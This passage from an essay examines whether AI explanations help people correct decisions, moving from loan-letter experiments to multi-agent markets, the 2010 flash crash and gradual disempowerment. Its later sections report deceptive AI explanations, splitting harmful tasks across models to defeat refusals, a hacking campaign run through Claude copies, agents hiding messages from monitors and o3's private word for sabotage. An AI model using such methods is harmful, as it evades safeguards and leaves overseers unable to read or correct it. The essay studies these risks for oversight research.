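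It did matter whether the people or the AI were better at the task. When people were better, the combination beat both by 0.46, and when the AI was better, the combination fell short of it by 0.54. One of the research teams used the same design for three tasks, two of which show this difference. In identifying birds, people alone were 81 per cent accurate, the AI 73 per cent, and the two together 90 per cent. In detecting fake hotel reviews, people alone were 55 per cent accurate, the AI 73 per cent, and the two together 69 per cent. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust advice about it.

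If this is right, our applicant is in a better position than the average participant. She may know nothing about credit risk, but she knows better than anyone whether she paid her bills. The clerk who reviews her case lacks that knowledge, and if the lender's model predicts defaults better than he does, the results suggest he will often overrule it when it is right. However, the results varied greatly between experiments, and an average across all kinds of explanation could hide some that work.

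More recent studies are discouraging. *Even explanations will not help in trusting [this] fundamentally biased system* (2025) reports two studies of predictive policing. In one, a hybrid explanation increased people's stated trust in the system but did not make them better at trusting it only when they should.

An organisation can easily use a language model to produce a fluent case for a wrong answer. Maes and colleagues (2025) tested how deceptive AI-written explanations affect people's beliefs. An earlier paper on this work, *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (2024), reports that such systems persuaded people more than honest ones did and could strengthen belief in misinformation. The explanations were meant to mislead, so the experiment shows how persuasive a false explanation can be, not how often ordinary systems produce one. The result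 should still worry anyone who would let a lender's language model write to refused applicants.

### Explanations that let people check

Some explanations do help people catch errors. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that people accept wrong answers partly because checking takes effort, which they weigh against the benefit of being right. Across five studies, 731 participants had to find which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80 per cent of the time. The explanation was a path drawn through the maze, and when the AI was wrong, the path went through a wall.

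The drawn path made no clear difference to how many wrong answers people accepted on mazes of 10 by 10 and 25 by 25 squares, but on mazes of 50 by 50, people who saw it accepted fewer. Written directions ("left, up, right") did not help, although they described the same route. When the researchers drew the path in blue from the point where it crossed a wall, none of the 15 people who saw it accepted a wrong answer. People also accepted fewer wrong answers when they earned 50 cents for each correct maze instead of one cent.

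*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) proposes as a general rule that explanations improve decisions to the extent that they let people verify the AI's answer. Fok and Weld compare this to mathematical problems whose solutions are hard to find but easy to check. If an AI says that Einstein was born in Ulm and highlights a sentence from a trusted source that says so, the reader can check the answer by reading that sentence. If the AI calls a film review positive and also highlights text, this time praise from the opening lines, the reader still has to read the rest, because the critic may have ended by calling the film terrible.

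To support the rule, Fok and Weld list 29 results from earlier research. They judged that the explanations let people verify the answer in five of these. In all five, people and AI together did better than either alone. The combination also did better in three of the other 24, but it did so without explanations too. The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld classified the explanations after the results were known, and five successes are not many.

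The experiments with reviews, law-school questions and mazes allow a closer look. The table's judgements about effort are rough.

| Task | Explanation | Was checking easier than doing the task? | Effect when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beer reviews | Influential words highlighted | No | People did worse |
| Law-school questions | Short argument for the answer | No | People did worse |
| Book reviews | Influential words highlighted | No | People did about 5 per cent better |
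| Small mazes | Path drawn on the maze | Hardly | No clear change |
| Medium mazes | Path drawn on the maze | Somewhat | No clear change |
| Large mazes | Path drawn on the maze | Yes | People accepted fewer wrong answers |
| Large mazes | Directions in words | Hardly | No clear change |
| Large mazes | Path drawn, with the error in blue | Yes, at a glance | Nobody accepted a wrong answer |

Most of the results fit the rule, provided that "verify" means checking an answer with clearly less effort than working it out. The book reviews do not fit. Bansal and colleagues suggest that the AI's mistakes there were obvious to most people, who may have learned to rely on it less. The medium mazes are also a problem for the rule, because Vasconcelos and colleagues had predicted that the drawn path would help. They suspect that these mazes were not hard enough. That may be true, but if researchers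 can say a task was too easy after any disappointing result, no experiment could count against the rule. To test it, they would have to measure the effort of checking beforehand.

The maze experiments also make errors easier to detect than they are in practice. Every wrong answer came with a path that visibly broke the rules, so the explanation always contained evidence of the error. Real systems often produce plausible explanations for wrong answers.

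A loan decision is harder to verify because it depends on a prediction. Fok and Weld imagine two identical loan applications for which an AI makes the same prediction. One borrower repays and the other defaults, and no explanation could have helped the clerk predict which one would default. But other parts of a decision can be verified. An applicant can check whether an entry on her file is true, and anyone with the lender's formula can check the arithmetic. If the lender's letter cites a "missed payment of £40, 3 March", the applicant can check her bank statement for March. If it cites only "payment history", she has nothing to look up, although both descriptions are accurate.

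Fok and Weld also argue that, for a single decision, being able to verify an answer matters more than having a faithful explanation. This is true of mazes, since a valid path proves that the exit is reachable however the AI found it, but not for someone contesting a decision. If the lender cites a missed payment in its letter but the model refused our applicant mainly because of her address, she can prove that she paid and still not get the loan.

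Someone who catches every error may still not know the right answer. In another of Fok and Weld's examples, an AI that sorts images is right only 10 per cent of the time, but its explanations show exactly when it is right. Someone who is 80 per cent accurate alone would reach 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 82 per cent with its help, and someone who is 50 per cent accurate would reach 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 55 per cent. Both spot all the AI's mistakes, but the less accurate person replaces half of them with mistakes of his own. A clerk who learns that a score is wrong may likewise replace it with another wrong score if he cannot assess the application himself.

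### Who checks the explanation?

Some scholars of European law object to replacing disclosure with explanation. They argue that transparency used to mean that outsiders could look at something for themselves, but in debates about AI it has come to mean that an organisation tells them about it. The organisation decides what to mention and how to present it, and it has a stake in what people conclude. Explanation can also help to justify secrecy, because if people can understand a decision without looking inside the system, letting them look seems unnecessary. Outsiders then can't tell whether the explanation is true.

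This is a practical danger because an explanation can predict a model's outputs perfectly while relying on different factors from the model. If nearly everyone in postcode group B rented and nearly everyone in group A owned their home, our lender could write that renting had counted against an applicant. Its letters would match its decisions almost every time without mentioning postcodes. A lender could also deliberately choose such an explanation to name a factor people accept and leave out one they would object to.

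The people who have to explain a decision may not have the facts they need to do so. In the Netherlands, an algorithm used to assess childcare benefits disproportionately flagged people with a migration background, and many families suffered severe financial harm. When people challenged decisions, officials said they had no access to the algorithm's inputs, and reportedly justified the decisions by citing its output.

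Defenders of explanation can answer that most people have no use for raw disclosure. The EU's highest court accepted this when it held that a credit agency could not satisfy a customer's right to an explanation by sending her a complex formula. In the experiments on apartment prices, laypeople who could see a model's formula were no better at correcting its worst mistake, and often worse. If the law gave our applicant a file of model weights instead of a letter, she would be worse off.

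This is a good reason to give her an explanation, but not to withhold the system from everyone else. The scholars who make the objection accept that citizens often cannot understand a system from disclosure alone. They want access for journalists, researchers and regulators, who can raise the alarm for others. An applicant can therefore receive a letter she can understand, while someone with access to the model tests whether such letters are true, for example by comparing its decisions on pairs of applications that differ only in postcode.

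### Checking instead of understanding

The argument from explanation to correction is more convincing if it depends less on understanding. Our applicant needed to learn only that a particular entry had counted against her, not how the lender's model works, and she already had the evidence that the entry was false. An explanation is likely to lead to a correction if it is specific enough for the recipient to check against something she knows or can look up, with no more effort than she is willing to make. Somebody independent also has to be able to test whether the explanation is faithful, and somebody with authority has to act on what the recipient finds.

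These conditions are realistic for false entries, wrong sums and mistaken identity. A refused applicant also has a much stronger incentive to check than someone who earns 50 cents a maze. The conditions are harder to meet when the rule itself is bad. The lender could tell the neighbour that a group A address would have raised his score from 18 to 38, which would alert him to the postcode gap. But he would still need the lender's figures, or a researcher or regulator who has them, to judge whether the gap is justified.

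Before relying on its letters, the lender can test whether they help applicants find errors. It could put known errors into copies of old files, have volunteers play the applicants, and give them the records that real applicants would have at home. Half would receive the lender's usual letter, and the other half would be told only that they had not met its criteria. If both groups found the same number of errors, the usual letter would be no more useful for finding errors than the one without an explanation, even if its readers were satisfied with it.

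## Institutions run by many AI systems

A lender can test its own letters because it controls the system that writes them, but nobody has that much control over a market in which thousands of companies and customers use AI systems to deal with one another. Many of these systems are agents, in which a language model plans a task, acts through software tools, observes the result and repeats the cycle.

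All five properties can apply to a market, a government agency or a network of agents, but they require more there than in a single model. Transparency has to cover what passes between the members as well as how each one works. Interpretability means following how their actions combine, and explainability means accounting for an outcome that nobody chose, such as a market crash. Legibility depends partly on whether people can read the messages that machines send each other. Contestability requires someone who can change how the whole institution runs, which a market may lack.

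### The flash crash

On 6 May 2010, US shares lost about $1 trillion of their value in 15 minutes, as Schroeder de Witt, Krawiecka and colleagues recount in *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), and soon regained most of it. Staff of the two regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, described the sequence in a joint report:

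1. At 2:32 p.m., a mutual-fund company began to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. These are futures whose price follows the S&P 500 share index.
2. Its program aimed to sell 9 per cent of the number of contracts traded in the previous minute, whatever the price.
3. High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought some of these contracts and then passed them back and forth. In 14 seconds they traded more than 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 more than they sold.
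4. At 2:45:28, an automatic safeguard paused trading in the contract for five seconds, after which its price began to recover.
5. Meanwhile, many automated traders had withdrawn from the market for individual shares. More than 20,000 trades went through at prices over 60 per cent away from those of a few minutes earlier, some at a penny and some at $100,000. The exchanges later cancelled them.

The selling rule was as easy to follow as our lender's formula, but its effect depended on who else was trading. If 100,000 contracts changed hands in one minute, the program would try to sell 9,000 in the next. If fast traders then passed contracts among themselves until the volume reached 200,000 a minute, it would try to sell 18,000, even though no new investor had arrived to buy them.

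The exchanges had recorded the trades, but investigators had to collect and match records from many markets and firms, and the joint report did not appear until 30 September, almost five months after the crash. Within three weeks of the crash, the SEC had proposed a single audit trail to link such records. It adopted the rule in 2012.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) distinguishes between auditable actions, which people can reconstruct, and legible actions, which people can understand. By September 2010, the regulators had reconstructed much of what happened, but people still disagreed about why it happened.

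Schroeder de Witt and colleagues report that a later study found that high-frequency algorithms did not cause the crash but contributed to it by exploiting temporary imbalances. Elsewhere in the paper, they cite the same study for the claim that trading algorithms can "collectively trigger" such a crash. In April 2015, US authorities charged Navinder Sarao, a London trader whom the joint report had not identified, with placing large orders that he intended to cancel, and said he had contributed to the crash. He pleaded guilty in 2016, but his plea does not settle how much he contributed.

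In June 2010, before there was an agreed cause, the SEC approved rules that paused trading in a large company's shares if the price moved by 10 per cent in five minutes. A pause like this can limit the damage from several possible causes, so noticing the problem was enough to justify it.

### Sound parts and a faulty whole

Markets can also go wrong even when every participant acts sensibly. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a Gradient Institute study for the Australian government, describes how customers' agents might all rush to the cheapest seller, push up its price and then rush to the next one.

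Suppose 1,000 borrowers have agents that move their loans each day to the cheaper of two lenders. The lender that gets all the business raises its interest rate by 0.3 percentage points the next day, and the lender that gets none cuts its rate by the same amount.

| Day | Rate at lender A | Rate at lender B | Where the loans go |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0% | 5.2% | A |
| 2 | 5.3% | 4.9% | B |
| 3 | 5.0% | 5.2% | A |

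The cycle never ends, and each lender needs enough money for 1,000 loans one day and none the next. Yet every agent can faithfully explain to its owner that it switched because the other lender was cheaper, and she can easily check that explanation. A borrower who stayed with lender A while everyone else kept moving would pay 5.15 per cent on average instead of 4.95, so her agent is right to switch. The problem is that 1,000 agents react to the same signal at once, and none of the explanations includes this.

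There is evidence that pricing programs can produce an outcome nobody ordered. Reid and colleagues cite research on German petrol stations, where profit margins rose by roughly 36 per cent in markets with two or three competitors after the stations adopted algorithmic pricing. The programs were not language models and had no explicit channel for communicating with each other. If a program had learned not to undercut its rivals, an explanation that they would match any cut could be accurate, but customers would still pay more.

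A system can also be unsafe even when each of its parts is safe. In an experiment that Schroeder de Witt and colleagues describe, researchers tried to produce vulnerable code with a capable model that refused harmful requests and with a weaker one whose safeguards they had removed. Each model alone succeeded less than 3 per cent of the time, but the two succeeded 43 per cent of the time when the researchers divided the work between them. According to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, a hacking group used a similar method for a cyber-espionage campaign. It split the campaign into harmless-looking tasks and had copies of Anthropic's Claude carry them out, so someone who read the instructions for one task might have found nothing wrong.

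Investigators may also lack the records they need to understand the system as a whole. *Towards a Trustworthy and Governable Internet of Agentics* (2026) points out that, even within one network, current software reveals little about why a delegated task failed or how an agent chose its tools. When agents belong to different organisations, each organisation keeps its own logs, and Reid and colleagues warn that nobody may be able to combine them. They propose shared identities for agents and a tamper-evident log in which each organisation signs its own entries. An organisation could not later disown an entry it had signed, though the entry could still be false.

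Better records will not always show who or what was at fault. Reid and colleagues use "diffuse causation" for harm that arises from many individually reasonable actions, none of them decisive. In the example of the two lenders, a complete log would show 1,000 correct decisions a day.

### Messages that people cannot read

Agents built on language models often write to each other in ordinary language, so people can read their messages. Reid and colleagues warn of a "legibility collapse", in which people no longer can. Agents that interact repeatedly may settle on whatever signals work best among themselves, and these may be hard for people to interpret. This could happen even if nothing pushes the agents to evade oversight. On the open internet, nobody has the authority to require readable messages, and auditors might discover the problem only when they need the record.

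Reid and colleagues cite Schroeder de Witt and colleagues for the point that shorthand and compressed signals help agents coordinate but make their messages harder for people to read. Neither group claims to have observed a collapse. Reid and colleagues say the chapter containing this warning explores what could happen and is not a forecast. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues describe their approach as anticipatory because it concerns threats that multi-agent systems make possible but that people have not yet widely observed.

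There is better evidence for parts of the process. *Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language*, a 2020 paper on language drift, reports that a model rewarded only for successful communication stopped producing grammatical sentences, and that also rewarding ordinary language reduced the problem. *Verifiable Semantics for Agent-to-Agent Communication* (2026) cites a report that OpenAI's model o3 consistently used "fudge" to mean "sabotage" in its reasoning, though this is an example of private vocabulary within one model rather than between agents.

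Investigators may find it difficult to translate the messages AI systems send each other, even if they collect every one. In *Successful Misunderstandings* (2025), simulated agents learned signals in separate environments and were able to coordinate even though they interpreted the signals differently. An investigator who worked out what a signal meant to its sender could therefore be wrong about what it meant to the receiver.

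Agents can also hide messages in text that looks ordinary. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues describe experiments in which language models did this while equally capable overseers monitored them. One defence is to have another program reword every message. When researchers tried this on a team of agents that wrote computer games, the number of fully successful attempts fell from 15 out of 50 to 3 or 4, and some capacity for hidden messages remained.

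Some designers are giving up readable messages on purpose. *Beyond tokens* (2026) reviews systems in which one model passes its internal numbers directly to another, which conveys far more information than text. It reports that designers tend to use the numbers for intermediate messages and keep ordinary language for final answers and other places where people need to oversee the system. A company or regulator can reverse this decision, whereas drift might have nobody in charge of it.

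A partial remedy is to require agents to attach a readable justification to each message. Reid and colleagues acknowledge that the justification may be unfaithful, a problem language models already have when they explain themselves. *Verifiable Semantics* instead tests agents on shared events and lets them rely only on terms they apply in much the same way. This reduced disagreement among fine-tuned language models by 51 per cent. The method helps agents understand each other, but people may still be unable to follow the conversation.

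### Understood and unresponsive

An institution could keep every message readable and still stop serving people. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that humanity could permanently lose its influence even if no AI system seized power.

Their argument starts with two reasons why economies, states and cultures serve people as well as they do. People steer them deliberately, for example by voting, striking and boycotting companies. Institutions also depend on people as workers, customers and taxpayers, which gives them a reason to meet people's needs. In the United States, about 60 per cent of national output goes to labour, and consumer spending accounts for about 70 per cent.

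Kulveit and colleagues expect both kinds of influence to weaken if AI can do most work better and more cheaply. Companies that insist on close human oversight would lose business to those that do not. People would earn less, so their spending would matter less. A state funded mainly by taxes on AI profits would have little incentive to represent its citizens. People might try to use the state to protect their economic position, but the companies replacing them would have growing wealth to spend on influencing policy and public opinion.

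Kulveit and colleagues think AI labour may be too fast, extensive and complex for people to oversee, and that its opacity could make regulation harder. Even in the milder of their two economic scenarios, where people may stay well off, almost all economic activity might eventually serve AI operations, such as building computing infrastructure and performing "human-incomprehensible calculations". But the main mechanism they describe would work without opacity, because it depends on institutions no longer needing people.

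Suppose our lender once earned 90 per cent of its income from households but now earns 98 per cent from companies run by AI. It announces that it will no longer make loans below £1 million because small ones are not worth the trouble. Everyone understands the rule and the reason for it, but if every household left, the lender would now lose 2 per cent of its income instead of 90. Understanding Robodebt was not enough to stop it either, though a court could still make the government respond.

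A tool that reveals problems cannot force an institution to act on them. *Analytic Abduction* (2026), which proposes a framework for people and AI systems to reason together, concedes that a manager could demand a decision even when the framework indicates the evidence is not good enough.

Dependence on people only partly explains how well institutions treat them. Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that states have committed genocide while depending on human labour. Conversely, pensioners in many countries keep their votes and incomes after they stop working, although the states that pay them still depend on other people's work. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, point out that delegating decisions does not by itself disempower people, because they may keep effective decision rights, the option to replace a system, and institutions that can revise the arrangement.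 The disagreement is therefore largely about whether such rights would survive once the most powerful organisations no longer needed the people who held them.

### Which steps the properties help with

The four steps of correction make it clearer where comprehension could help with an institution of this kind.

| Property | What it would provide | Steps it would help with |
|---|---|---|
| Legibility | Messages and warning signs that people can read in time | Noticing |
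| Transparency | Linked records of what agents did, and figures on who earns and decides | Noticing; finding the cause |
| Interpretability | A way to follow how the members' actions combine | Finding the cause |
| Explainability | An account of the outcome, with its justification if people ask for one | Finding the cause; judging it |
| Contestability | A forum with power over the shared rules | Judging the cause; changing it |

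Only contestability directly gives people the power to make a change, and only while the institution has to obey the forum. Sahoo (2026) argues in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* that people could also lose the expertise and standing they need to bring a challenge. In his simulation, human capacity was irreversibly lost after 15 to 20 years, or after 25 to 35 years with safeguards that included contestability. These figures come from the model's assumptions rather than observations, so they are weak evidence about what would happen.

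Even a delay could be valuable, and the best argument for comprehension is that it would let people act while they still had influence. Kulveit and colleagues give this some support, since they think economic growth could mask the shift in power and call for research to estimate how far disempowerment has gone. Suppose people need at least 30 per cent of national income to force a reform through, and their share falls from 60 per cent by 3 points a year. They have ten years to act. If good statistics alert them in year 5, they still have 45 per cent, but if they notice only in year 12, they have 24 per cent, which is too little to force the reform.

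Kulveit and colleagues would reply that people might notice in time and still fail to coordinate, because any company or country that held back would fall behind its competitors. Early warning may therefore not be enough, but without it people would have even less time to reach an agreement. The most useful warning might come from figures on dependence, such as the share of a government's revenue that comes from people's wages, and an explanation of an AI model would not reveal those figures.
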